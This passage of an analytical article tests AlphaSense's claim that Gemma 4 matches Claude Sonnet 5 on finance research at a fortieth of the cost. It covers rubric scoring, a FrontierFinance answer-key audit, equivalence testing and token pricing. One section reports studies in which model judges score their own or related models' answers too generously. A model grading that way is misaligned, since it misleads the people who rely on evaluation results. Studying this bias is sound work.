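| Authority | Filings, transcripts and expert calls ahead of brokers' notes, and brokers' notes ahead of news |
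| Breadth | Independent sources and a range of views, with several articles on one press release counting once |
| References | Specific figures, dates, quotations and named sources |
| Synthesis | Evidence that connects across sources, using the same definitions, periods and units |

Roughly 40% of the positive points are for timeliness, authority and breadth. AlphaSense gives less weight to being on topic because it assumes that already. Its search system ranks documents partly by date and source type, so these weights probably widen its lead over the vector search baseline. They matter less for comparing Gemma with Sonnet 5, since both used the same search system.

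### The restaurant rubric in points

Ackerson and Campos publish one rubric, in shortened form, for the sample question about same-store sales at seven restaurant chains.

| Requirement | Points |
|---|---|
| Dated commentary or a figure on second-quarter sales, for each of the seven chains | 4 each, 28 in all |
| Second-quarter and full-year figures from company documents dated 1 May to 13 July 2026 | 5 |
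| At least two independent types of source | 2 |
| Nothing at all on at least one chain | −5 |
| Only vague commentary on any chain, with no figure | −3 |

The positive points total 35. Suppose a model finds good company documents for six chains, backs them up with brokers' notes, and finds nothing on Wendy's. It earns 24 points for the six chains, 5 for company sources and 2 for breadth, then loses 5 for the missing chain, for a total of 26.

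Suppose another model finds a broker's note on every chain, but each note mentions only "improving" sales. Judges can give half credit for this evidence, so the seven chains earn 14 points. The model gets nothing for company sources or breadth and loses 3 points for vagueness, which leaves 11. An analyst would probably also find six solid entries more useful than seven vague ones.

AlphaSense has not published how it converts points into a final score, so these totals are only an illustration. It also doesn't say whether failing a "mandatory" requirement has any effect beyond the lost points.

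Under the rubric, a model loses nine points for missing one chain but only four more for missing a second, because five of the first nine are a penalty that applies only once. The analyst asked for seven lines on the second quarter and seven on the full year, yet the seven largest blocks of points cover only the second quarter. A model that found nothing about the full year would lose at most five of the 35 points.

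The requirement for company figures may also be impossible to meet in full, because McDonald's and Domino's reported after the permitted dates. The rubric gives no points for finding that a figure doesn't exist yet. A generator that can't see the documents can be expected to make this kind of mistake, and a person checking the rubric against a reporting calendar would have caught it.

### Marks for evidence and marks for answers

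Under the restaurant rubric, the judges mark the documents a model finds and ignore what it writes about them. They don't deduct points for irrelevant documents, so the first model in the example would still have 26 points if it had also collected 200 articles about pizza ovens.

The written answer is marked against a separate rubric, on which Gemma and Sonnet 5 both score 1.34. Ackerson and Campos use the two sets of marks to tell whether a weak answer comes from the evidence a model found or from how the model read that evidence. For example, a model that retrieves the right Domino's transcript but copies out the previous quarter's growth rate would get full marks for evidence and should lose marks for the answer.

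AlphaSense has not published an answer rubric, even for a sample question. The answer rubrics may use the same axes and weights, but that is a guess. Readers can't tell how much a wrong number lowers a score, or whether a long, padded answer scores better than a short one. Those details could easily favour one of the two models.

### From points to 1.34

The 1.34 is a median, measured against the vector search baseline of 1.0. A median is the middle value when the results are in order. It can be calculated in two ways here, which can give different values, as an invented example with three questions shows.

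| | Baseline | Model A | A ÷ baseline | Model B | B ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Question 2 | 40 | 44 | 1.1 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Question 3 | 20 | 36 | 1.8 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Median | 20 | 36 | 1.5 | 24 | 1.5 |

One method divides each of a model's scores by the baseline's score on the same question and then takes the median of the ratios, which gives Model A 1.5. The other divides the model's median score by the baseline's median score, which gives Model A 36 ÷ 20, or 1.8.

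The choice of method can create or remove a tie. Models A and B both score 1.5 by the first method, but by the second Model A scores 1.8 and Model B scores 1.2. The two methods would usually give closer results with 245 questions than with three, but AlphaSense doesn't specify which it used, and Gemma and Sonnet 5 might not be exactly tied under the other one.

The first method also works poorly when baseline scores are low. If the baseline earns 2 points on a question and a model earns 6, the ratio is 3, even if both answers are poor. If penalties reduce the baseline to zero, the ratio is undefined. The median limits the influence of extreme values, but AlphaSense would still have needed a rule for the zeros.

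### An audit of a similar test

Outsiders can't check AlphaSense's rubrics, but they can check those of a similar test. On 13 August 2026, eight days after AlphaSense's article, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) published 220 finance research questions with 11,543 rubric items in *FrontierFinance*. They work for Samaya, which sells an AI research platform to investors. AlphaSense's classification includes all six of their question types.

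The two companies mark answers differently. Samaya had finance experts write the items and other experts review them. Many items state a specific fact that the answer should contain, so together they form an answer key. Three judge models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, decide by majority vote whether an answer satisfies each item. A question's score is the share of its items that the answer satisfies. The overall score, on which Samaya's own system came first, is the average across questions, so a question with 300 items counts no more than one with seven.

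The Agentic Analyst, a newsletter whose author used to be a hedge fund analyst, then audited the keys. The author read all 220 by hand, ran further checks with language models, and judged 163 of them, or 74%, to be flawed. In 75 cases the flaws seemed serious enough to make a correct answer fail. The audit sorts the errors into six groups:

- **Arbitrary lists.** One question asks for the top ten quantum computing companies without defining "top", and the key accepts one particular list, which leaves out IonQ.
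- **Opinion treated as fact.** Of 199 items for a question on Norwegian Cruise Line, 191 reproduce one analyst's debt model, including its assumptions.
- **Marking the wrong thing.** A question asks for Molson Coors' sales volumes, but 52 of the 53 essential data items check revenue.
- **Contradictions.** One key requires an answer to link higher expected earnings to rising share prices and also to call the relationship negative.
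- **Wrong figures.** One key's market shares imply that two makers of cash machines earn about $15 billion a year between them from the business. The same key puts their actual revenue at $2.6 billion each.
- **Wrong periods.** A question from October 2025 asks about the latest reported quarter, and all 64 items refer to the quarter that ended in March.

Two nearly identical questions about the payments company Marqeta show the effect on scores. One has eight items and the other has 44, including 30 for a table of past figures that neither question asks for. The same system's scores on the two questions differed by 12 points.

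The auditor is a self-described competitor of Samaya and so had a reason to find fault. To test for bias, the auditor mixed 73 keys marked as broken with 20 marked as sound and removed the labels. For each key, one AI agent argued that it was defective, a second defended it, and a third ruled. The auditor ran the test twice, once with GPT-5.6 Sol and once with Claude Opus 5.

| Result of the blind check | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Both |
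|---|---|---|---|
| Found a problem, of 73 suspect keys | 67 | 73 | 67 |
| Would fail a correct answer, of 73 suspect keys | 54 | 29 | 26 |

Both models also found problems in five of the 20 supposedly sound keys. That rate is much lower than for the suspect keys, so the audit seems to have found real faults. But the check covered fewer than half of the 163 flagged keys, and probably the worst ones. The 74% figure therefore still depends mostly on the auditor's judgement.

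The models disagreed most about which flaws were fatal. A third model, acting as arbitrator, ruled the flaw fatal in 39 of the 72 cases it completed, a count between those of the other two. When the author repeated 20 cases without changes, Claude gave the same ruling on 19 and GPT on 11. Between 13% and 25% of the 220 questions have a key that would fail a correct answer, depending on whether the lower or higher count is used. Even 13% is a lot for a test whose top two systems are 1.6 points apart, according to the audit.

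All 11 published systems scored lower on the types of question with more flawed keys. The auditor also takes this as a sign that the flaws lowered the scores, but this argument is weaker than the last. Broad, open-ended questions are harder both to answer and to write a key for, so the pattern could appear even if the flaws had little effect on the scores.

Samaya doesn't appear to have replied to the audit, but Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues concede in their paper that some questions are subjective and that two equally good answers can receive different scores. They argue that these differences average out over many unrelated items. Averaging works for scattered errors, but much less well when 191 items come from one analyst's model.

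### Which of these faults AlphaSense avoids

AlphaSense's rubric generator receives only the question and its date, so it can't copy one analyst's answer. The restaurant rubric, for example, requires a sales figure for McDonald's but doesn't specify the number. A rubric like that can't penalise an answer for differing from one analyst's debt model, and it is less likely to contain a wrong number.

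AlphaSense's models also had little chance to benefit from hindsight, because AlphaSense ran its test in July 2026 on questions about the situation at that time. The audit found that models taking Samaya's test could search the live web in 2026 for questions dated as early as 2024. One question was about what four possible results of the 2024 US election would mean for markets, and a model could look up who won. Samaya told every system to work from the question's date, but it cut off later documents only in its own system's index.

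Nobody outside AlphaSense can check for the other faults. The restaurant rubric has a date problem, and its thin coverage of the full-year figures is a mild case of marking the wrong thing, but one sample isn't enough to tell how common such problems are among the 245 rubrics. Ackerson and Campos don't say whether experts reviewed the rubrics or whether anyone compared the judges' marks with those of human analysts.

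Faulty requirements don't necessarily favour either Gemma or Sonnet 5. A requirement that no model can meet lowers every score, and one that every answer meets raises every score. Neither kind helps to distinguish the two models, so a rubric full of them makes a close result more likely.

### How well models write rubrics

Research on this question is mostly discouraging. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges preferred the same answer as people did in 1,147 pairs. Judges that wrote their own rubrics agreed with people 47% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same judges reached 73% to 85% with rubrics written by people. The researchers chose hard cases, many with a worse answer that was longer or better presented, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary work.

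In one example, a user asks what savings of 120,000 over 30 years will produce but gives no interest rate. The human rubric gives credit for asking for the rate, while the model's rubric gives credit for assuming 3% and doing the arithmetic. The restaurant rubric is similarly weak because it gives no credit for recognising that information is missing.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, tested a more careful method, in which a model drafts several rubrics, fills the gaps and removes misleading items. They used the generated rubrics to rank answers from eight models, then compared these rankings with those from expert rubrics. On 656 finance and law tasks, the average correlation was 0.516, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. That was the best result for any method on any of their four sets of tasks with expert rubrics, but they still recommend that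 experts review every generated rubric. The correlation is for individual tasks, and some of the disagreement would cancel out in a score based on 245 questions, unless the generated rubrics all err in the same direction.

Expert rubrics aren't a perfect standard either, as the FrontierFinance audit suggests. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 48 expert rubrics from two tests of AI models and found that 10 gave more weight to the requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three analysts compared automatic and expert rubrics for 45 finance questions without knowing which was which. On the 18 questions where the automatic rubric was longer, they preferred it in 39 of 54 judgements. The analysts were in-house, and the longer rubrics may just have looked more thorough,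 but automatic rubrics are not always worse than expert ones.

### How well models apply them

Models are better at applying a rubric than at writing one. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three model judges with three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, on 4,052 decisions about finance reports. The models' majority verdict matched the analysts' 90% of the time. On average, a model and an analyst agreed slightly more often (85%) than two analysts did (81%).

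High agreement among the judges is weaker evidence. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer rubric wording made model judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

The judges may also need to know the right answers. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had models answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and then mark one another's work. When the judges had full rubrics, which usually included the official answer, the quality of the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores and the choice of judge explained 0.2%.

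Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answers changed almost nothing. Removing the official answers as well lowered a measure of the judges' reliability from 0.888 to 0.628 (1 would mean the judges were interchangeable) and raised scores by about seven points out of 100. On questions that a judge could check only against the official answer, the score gap between better and worse answers shrank to about a third.

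AlphaSense's published rubric has detailed criteria but doesn't give the correct answers. A judge with only that rubric can check that an answer includes a percentage for Domino's growth, but not whether the percentage is right, so the incorrect figure in Ackerson and Campos' own example would pass. Judges could catch such errors by comparing each answer with its source documents, but AlphaSense doesn't say whether they did.

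Lin's essay questions come closest to AlphaSense's, since they had no official answers and some had detailed criteria. The models' marks were within 0.04 of one another on a scale from 0 to 1, however much guidance the judges had. Without human markers, Lin couldn't determine whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. The same doubt applies to Gemma's tie with Sonnet 5, because two-thirds of AlphaSense's questions call for open synthesis. AlphaSense's judges must have been able to tell some answers apart, though, since they scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 1.73 and Inkling at 1.29.

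### Judges that favour their own answers

A model judge may also be too generous to answers written by itself or by related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this bias even on requirements that software can check, such as whether a text contains commas. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Lin found no sign of favouritism between Sonnet 5 and a small GPT model, perhaps because most of those judges' rubrics included official answers.

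Pombal and colleagues' results on medical conversations include the predecessors of the two models that AlphaSense found to be tied. The researchers compared each judge with the majority view of five judges and adjusted for how strict it was in general. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own answers over those of Gemma 3 27B by 1.6 points out of 100. GPT-5, whose own answers were not part of that comparison, favoured Sonnet over Gemma by 4.6 points. The Gemma model also slightly favoured Sonnet.

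If newer judges behave the same way, Gemma 4 may have deserved a little more than 1.34 compared with Sonnet 5. AlphaSense doesn't name its judges or say how many it used, so nobody outside the company can correct for this.

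## What it means that two models scored the same

Ackerson and Campos write that Gemma "matches" Sonnet 5 on answer quality. Readers could take this to mean any of three things, each of which requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| The two median scores are equal | The two medians | Yes |
| AlphaSense looked for a difference and found none | A statistical test, or a margin of error | No |
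| The two models are equivalent on this work | A limit on how big a difference can be before it matters, and data showing that the true difference is smaller | No |

Another 245 questions, or a second attempt at the same ones, would probably have produced slightly different medians by chance. Readers can't tell how different, because Ackerson and Campos publish no margins of error, repeat runs or scores for individual questions. Rounding could also hide a difference of almost 0.01 between two scores of 1.34, but that is too small to worry about.

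### Why finding no difference isn't enough

If AlphaSense had run a standard significance test on the two models and found no significant difference, one could still be better, because a weak test can easily miss a real difference. Two models that answer only three questions each will rarely show a significant difference, even if one is much better. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that around half of scientific papers mistake a non-significant result for proof of no effect.

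An equivalence test avoids this mistake. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then runs two tests to check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. A simpler way to do this is to calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference, and check whether all of it is inside the margin.

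Halsey's invented example compares the heart rates of red deer when they walk and when they rut. The biologist decides beforehand that a difference of less than 10 beats a minute doesn't matter. In both versions of the data, a standard test finds no significant difference. In the first, the interval lies entirely between −10 and +10, so the biologist can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. In the second, the interval extends past −10, and the biologist needs more data. Someone who looked only at the standard test would have reported "no difference" both times.

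Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, traces equivalence testing to drug research, where scientists sometimes want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. AlphaSense makes much the same claim about Gemma. Lakens also points out that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language than the other, but by at most 4.8 percentage points, well inside the researchers' margin of 10.

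A buyer considering Gemma to save money needs to know only that it isn't worse than Sonnet 5 by more than a chosen margin. A non-inferiority test checks this. It is half of an equivalence test, which also checks that Gemma isn't better by more than the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends non-inferiority tests for comparing a model with a rival that has some other advantage, such as lower cost. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines an "efficiency gain" as non-inferior performance with lower use of at least one resource. AlphaSense is in effect claiming an efficiency gain for Gemma, but without specifying a margin.

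Choosing the margin takes judgement. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 percentage points for accuracy. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points to compare eight leading models, and repeats the tests at 3 and 7 points to show how much the choice matters. Researchers should set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can pick one that gives the answer they want.

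Many published comparisons have the same problem as AlphaSense's. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model (one whose parameters are stored less precisely to save memory) was as good as the original. None of the 16 stated in advance the margin within which two scores would count as equal, and none came with the question-by-question results a reader would need to check the claim.

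### How large the error might be

Gemma and Sonnet 5 answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. Some questions are hard for every model, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes much of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison whenever two models take the same test. (Miller works for Anthropic.)

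Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that on a test of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant. Pairing the two models' results on each question reduces that threshold to 8 points. Also asking each question many times and averaging the scores reduces it to 2 to 4 points.

AlphaSense hasn't published its question-by-question differences, so any estimate of the error needs an assumption. Suppose the differences between Gemma's and Sonnet 5's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them are then within 0.5 of the average difference. The standard error of the average is

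0.5 / √245 ≈ 0.032

and the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±0.06. A median is usually less precise than a mean. For a bell curve its interval is about a quarter wider, which gives ±0.08. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumed standard deviation | 95% interval, mean | 95% interval, median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | ±0.03 | ±0.04 |
| 0.5 | ±0.06 | ±0.08 |
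| 1.0 | ±0.13 | ±0.16 |

With the middle assumption, and treating the scores as means, Gemma could plausibly be anything from 0.06 worse than Sonnet 5 to 0.06 better.

According to Lakens' tables, if the standard deviation is 0.5 and there is no true difference between the models, AlphaSense would need about 215 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 0.10 of each other, and about 857 to show that they are within 0.05. Its test had 245 questions, which is enough for the 0.10 margin but far too few for 0.05. A margin of 0.10 may still be too loose, because it is nearly a third of the 0.34 by which both models beat the baseline.

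The true error could be larger, because these calculations leave out error from the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two sets of judgements by language models, one on safety and one on political ideology. Adding questions doesn't fix this if the same judge marks them all. A similar correction here would widen ±0.06 to between ±0.13 and ±0.21. That range is probably too wide for comparing two models, because a strict judge would mark both down. But a judge that prefers one model's style would still distort the result.

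Related questions can also make a test less precise than its size suggests. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. AlphaSense doesn't say how many of its questions concern the same companies or events.

### The five models at the bottom of the table

If a gap of 0.06 could be due to chance, AlphaSense's test also can't distinguish Gemma and Sonnet 5 from GLM-5.2, Haiku 4.5 and Inkling, which all scored within 0.05 of them. The scores would then be almost as good evidence that Haiku 4.5 and Inkling match Sonnet 5 as that Gemma does.

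The exact tie is also not very surprising. If five scores fell at random on the six values from 1.29 to 1.34, at least two would match about 90% of the time. Gemma's presence in this group is more informative than the tie.

The higher scores look more clearly different from the tied pair's. Kimi K3 is 0.10 above the pair and Opus 4.8 is 0.26 above it. But nine models make 36 pairs, and with that many comparisons a few gaps will look significant by chance. A strict correction for this widens the margin from ±0.06 to about ±0.10, which puts Kimi K3's lead in doubt but not Opus 4.8's.

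*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found the same problem with a much larger test. Six small models answered 1,497 questions, and their scores spanned 5.3 percentage points. Five of the 15 pairs of models seemed to differ significantly, but only three did after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The five models may be about equally good at this work, perhaps because AlphaSense Search does so much of it for them. Their scores may also be close because the test is bad at detecting differences between them.

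Two models may score the same because the test doesn't separate them. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve got the same result on 148 questions, so more than a third of the test didn't help distinguish them. The scores also depended on how the answers were marked. Software that compared the answers with a reference text gave scores from 75% to 90%. A model judge gave the same answers a narrower range of scores, from 87% to 95%, and ranked the models quite differently.

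AlphaSense's test separates the best models from the weakest, but it could miss differences between models in the lower half. Sonnet 5, Haiku and Gemma scored nearly the same on it, even though Anthropic sells Sonnet as a more capable line than Haiku, and Gemma scored only half as much as Sonnet 5's predecessor on Artificial Analysis's general index.

AlphaSense could find out which reading is right by deliberately weakening one of the models, for instance by hiding a fifth of the relevant documents from Sonnet 5, and running the test again. If the score barely moved, the test would be too insensitive to support a claim of equivalence. If the score fell clearly below 1.29, the cluster would be better evidence that the models are alike.

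The order within the cluster probably means little. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on five well-known tests, using only the half of the questions that least favoured any one family of models. The overall rankings hardly changed, but on four of the tests, 31% to 47% of the pairs that had been within one percentage point swapped places. With random halves of the same tests, 11% to 25% of those pairs did. A bank whose questions differ from AlphaSense's could easily find Haiku 4.5 ahead of both Gemma and Sonnet 5.

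### What a median hides

A median also hides rare, bad failures. Suppose one model scores 1.34 on all 245 of AlphaSense's questions, and another scores 1.34 on 221 but fails completely on the other 24, about a tenth. Both would have a median of 1.34.

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Mean | 1.34 | 1.21 |
| Mean of the worst fifth (49 questions) | 1.34 | 0.68 |

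The erratic model could fail on as many as 122 questions without changing its median. Real scores vary more than this, so a model with many failures would have to do slightly better than its rival on the other questions to have the same median. If it failed on only a tenth of the questions, it wouldn't need to be much better on the rest.

Two models with the same average score can differ in how bad their worst answers are. An analyst would notice the difference within a week, and its importance would depend on how much harm a wrong answer did. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) therefore reports the worst score and the mean of the worst fifth alongside the ordinary mean. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn that an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other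 1%. They tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

No published evidence suggests that either model is erratic. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the more accurate agents in a small sample were also more consistent, so accuracy and consistency may often go together. But smaller models might fail more often on unusual questions, and a median score would be a poor way to detect those failures.

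Models with equal scores can also get different ordinary questions right. Singh compared compressed models with their originals 1,707 times. In 145 of those comparisons, the two had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a compressed model lost 34 correct answers out of 198 and gained 34 others. Gemma and Sonnet 5 come from different companies, so there is even less reason to expect them to get the same questions right.

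Ackerson and Campos say that no model wins more than a plurality of the questions, and that different models do best at extracting figures, screening companies and writing long syntheses. Such a split is unsurprising among nine models, and it doesn't show how Gemma compares directly with Sonnet 5. But if Gemma were better at extracting figures and Sonnet 5 were better at long syntheses, the two could tie overall, while a firm that mostly needs one kind of work would see a clear gap.

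### The case for the claim, and what would settle it

AlphaSense's comparison still has strengths. Both models answered the same questions with the same search system, and AlphaSense set the rubrics before either model started. The models scored the same, so chance is about as likely to have favored Sonnet 5 as Gemma.

Showing that Gemma is good enough for much less money takes weaker evidence than showing that it is as good as Sonnet 5. If Gemma were really 0.06 worse, its gain over the baseline would be about 18% smaller than Sonnet 5's, at around one-fortieth of the cost. Many buyers would accept that. They might hesitate at a shortfall of 0.21, which is more than 60% of Sonnet 5's gain, but a true difference that large seems unlikely given the tie. AlphaSense's result gives reasonable support to the "good enough" claim for typical questions, but little support for the worst answers.

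To show that the two models are equivalent, AlphaSense would have to state the largest difference it considers negligible. It would also have to publish the average difference between the models' scores on the same questions, with a 90% confidence interval that falls entirely within that margin. Running each model several times would reduce the effect of luck. Using several judges, and checking them against human analysts on a sample, would show how much the result depends on the grading. Counts of wins, losses and ties would reveal differences that cancel out in the average, and the mean score on the worst fifth of answers would reveal bad failures.

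*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) shows that such a report can be short. It compares a system built on a 7-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter model on 80 business data tasks. The smaller system won 27, lost 8 and tied 45. Its success rate was 24 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 11 to 38. Its cost per correct answer was 71% lower, and the paper gives an interval for that figure too. The researchers had decided beforehand to write "outperforms" only if the interval for the difference excluded zero.

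AlphaSense must have a score for each model on each question, since it calculated medians from them. It could publish those scores without revealing the questions, and outsiders could then do most of these calculations. It's too late to set a margin in advance for the July run, but Ackerson and Campos promise regular benchmarks, so AlphaSense could announce a margin before the next one.

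## What "forty times cheaper" measures

AlphaSense's factor of 40 compares costs per question. Each round of searching takes a separate call to the model, and the cost of a question is the sum of the charges for all its calls:

cost per question = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

A model reads input tokens and writes output tokens, which include any step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Ackerson and Campos use the median of this total for each model. They show the costs in a chart and give no dollar amounts in the text, but list prices allow a rough estimate of the ratio.

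### Rebuilding the ratio from list prices

Sonnet 5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as in July 2026, although Anthropic now classes it as a legacy model.

Gemma has no single price because any company can host it. In July the hosting company Doubleword charged $0.12 for input and $0.35 for output for immediate answers, and in August AnotherWrapper's *Gemma 4 31B Pricing* listed $0.14 and $0.40. Prices have changed little since. In November, most of the 15 companies offering the model on the marketplace OpenRouter charged about $0.08 to $0.20 for input and $0.14 to $0.50 for output, according to OpenRouter's *Google: Gemma 4 31B*.

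Suppose each model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 3,000 to answer a question, and Gemma costs $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. Sonnet 5 would cost 20 cents for reading and 3 cents for writing, about 15 times Gemma's total of about 1.5 cents.

Sonnet 5's input price is 14 times Gemma's and its output price is 25 times Gemma's. If both models use the same number of tokens, the cost ratio must therefore fall between 14 and 25, and no mix of input and output can raise it to 40. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) takes 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens as a typical agent task, which gives a ratio of 18.

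At these prices, Sonnet 5 must also have used more tokens than Gemma. In the first example, it would have used about 2.6 times as many, so a question would cost about 61 cents with Sonnet 5 and 1.5 cents with Gemma. These amounts are only illustrative because they depend on the assumed 100,000 tokens.

AlphaSense may also have priced Sonnet 5 at the $3 and $15 that Anthropic was still planning to charge from September. At those prices, Sonnet 5 would cost 23 times as much as Gemma for the same number of tokens, and it would need to use only about 1.8 times as many tokens to cost forty times as much.

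### Why Sonnet 5 may have used more tokens

A few extra searches can add a lot of tokens, because a model often rereads its earlier results in every call. Suppose each search returns 10,000 tokens and the harness keeps them all in front of the model. The model reads 10,000 tokens after the first search, 20,000 after the second, and so on. After n searches it has read

10,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. That comes to 100,000 tokens for four searches, 210,000 for six and 280,000 for seven. Sonnet 5 could therefore have used 2.6 times as many tokens as Gemma with fewer than twice as many searches. The effect would be weaker if AlphaSense's harness removes old results, which Ackerson and Campos don't discuss.

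It isn't clear that Sonnet 5 searched more than Gemma. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a useless search tool, Sonnet 5 was the only one that partly stopped using it on its own, but the experiment didn't include Gemma.

Sonnet 5's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, probably also contributed. Anthropic says the same text produces about 30% more tokens with Sonnet 5 than with Sonnet 4.6. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reported that Anthropic had made a similar change with Opus 4.7, for which one developer measured an increase of 33% to 47%.

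Those figures compare newer Claude models with older ones, and Gemma's tokenizer may split financial text differently from any of them. If it produces about as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6's, the difference in tokenizers accounts for a factor of 1.3, and six searches instead of four would be enough to account for the remaining factor of 2.

The remaining candidate is reasoning. The developer and blogger Simon Willison noted at Sonnet 5's launch that it reasons before it answers unless the user turns this off. Its default effort setting is high. Cerebras' *Gemma 4 31B* states that Gemma's reasoning is off by default on Cerebras, the hosting service AlphaSense mentions. If AlphaSense tested Gemma there and kept both models' default settings, Sonnet 5 reasoned at length and Gemma didn't reason.

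That could account for much of the cost gap, since Sonnet 5's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens. If Sonnet 5 read 200,000 tokens and wrote 20,000, a question would cost 60 cents, again about 40 times Gemma's 1.5 cents. Gemma's tie would then be more impressive, because Gemma would have matched a reasoning model without reasoning. But a firm could also lower Sonnet 5's effort, and might lose little quality. AlphaSense's factor of 40 may therefore overstate the cost gap between Gemma and the most economical way to use Sonnet 5.

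Sonnet 5 seems to use a lot of tokens in general. SoftwareSeni's *Why Claude Sonnet 5 Costs More Than Its Per-Token Price Suggests* cites tests by Artificial Analysis where it cost about $2.29 per task, roughly 15% more than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's tokens are more expensive, so Sonnet 5 must have used about 1.9 times as many if the calculation assumed prices of $3 and $15, or 2.9 times as many if it assumed $2 and $10. These results make a factor of 2.6 believable, although the tests didn't use finance questions and the comparison isn't with Gemma.

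### Kimi K3 and Opus 5

AlphaSense's other cost comparisons show how misleading token prices can be. Benzinga's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Cheaper Than Chinese AI After All* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 13% less per question than Kimi K3, and that Opus 4.8 cost about half as much as Kimi K3. Ackerson and Campos put Opus 5 at five times the cost of Opus 4.8.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost per question (Kimi K3 = 1) | Relative answer quality |
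|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | About 0.5 | 1.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | About 2.5 | 1.46 |

Kimi K3 has the lowest output price of the four, but it cost more per question than two of the others. Going by output prices alone, it used about 2.3 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.3 times as many as Opus 4.8. Ackerson and Campos say it uses them to gather material before it can answer.

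Opus 5 had the same prices as Opus 4.8. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, 20% less than Opus 5, so Opus 5 must have cost $5 and $25. The fivefold difference therefore comes entirely from the number of tokens. In the search example above, going from four searches to nine or ten would produce it.

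These rankings can change with the effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that, on the company's general tests at low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.26 per task and Kimi K3 cost $1.15. At maximum effort, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Kimi K3 was slightly cheaper, at $0.95 against $1.04. The two comparisons probably used different versions of the tests, since Kimi K3 cost more at low effort in the first than at maximum effort in the second. Even so, a cost comparison without effort settings is hard to reproduce.

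The Opus 5 result also puts an upper limit on Gemma's cost relative to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was the most expensive model per question, so Sonnet 5 cost at most five times as much as Opus 4.8. Gemma cost one-fortieth as much as Sonnet 5, so it cost at most about an eighth as much as Opus 4.8. This limit doesn't depend on any guess about tokens or hosts. A buyer may find it more useful than the factor of 40, because Opus 4.8 gave clearly better answers than Sonnet 5 and may not have cost more.

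### Discounts and averages

Ackerson and Campos don't say whether their costs include caching, a discount on text that a model has read in an earlier call. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for rereading cached text, a tenth of the normal price, and $2.50 per million for storing it the first time. In the four-search example, 60,000 of the 100,000 input tokens are repeats, so caching would cut the cost of using Sonnet 5 from 23 cents to about 14.

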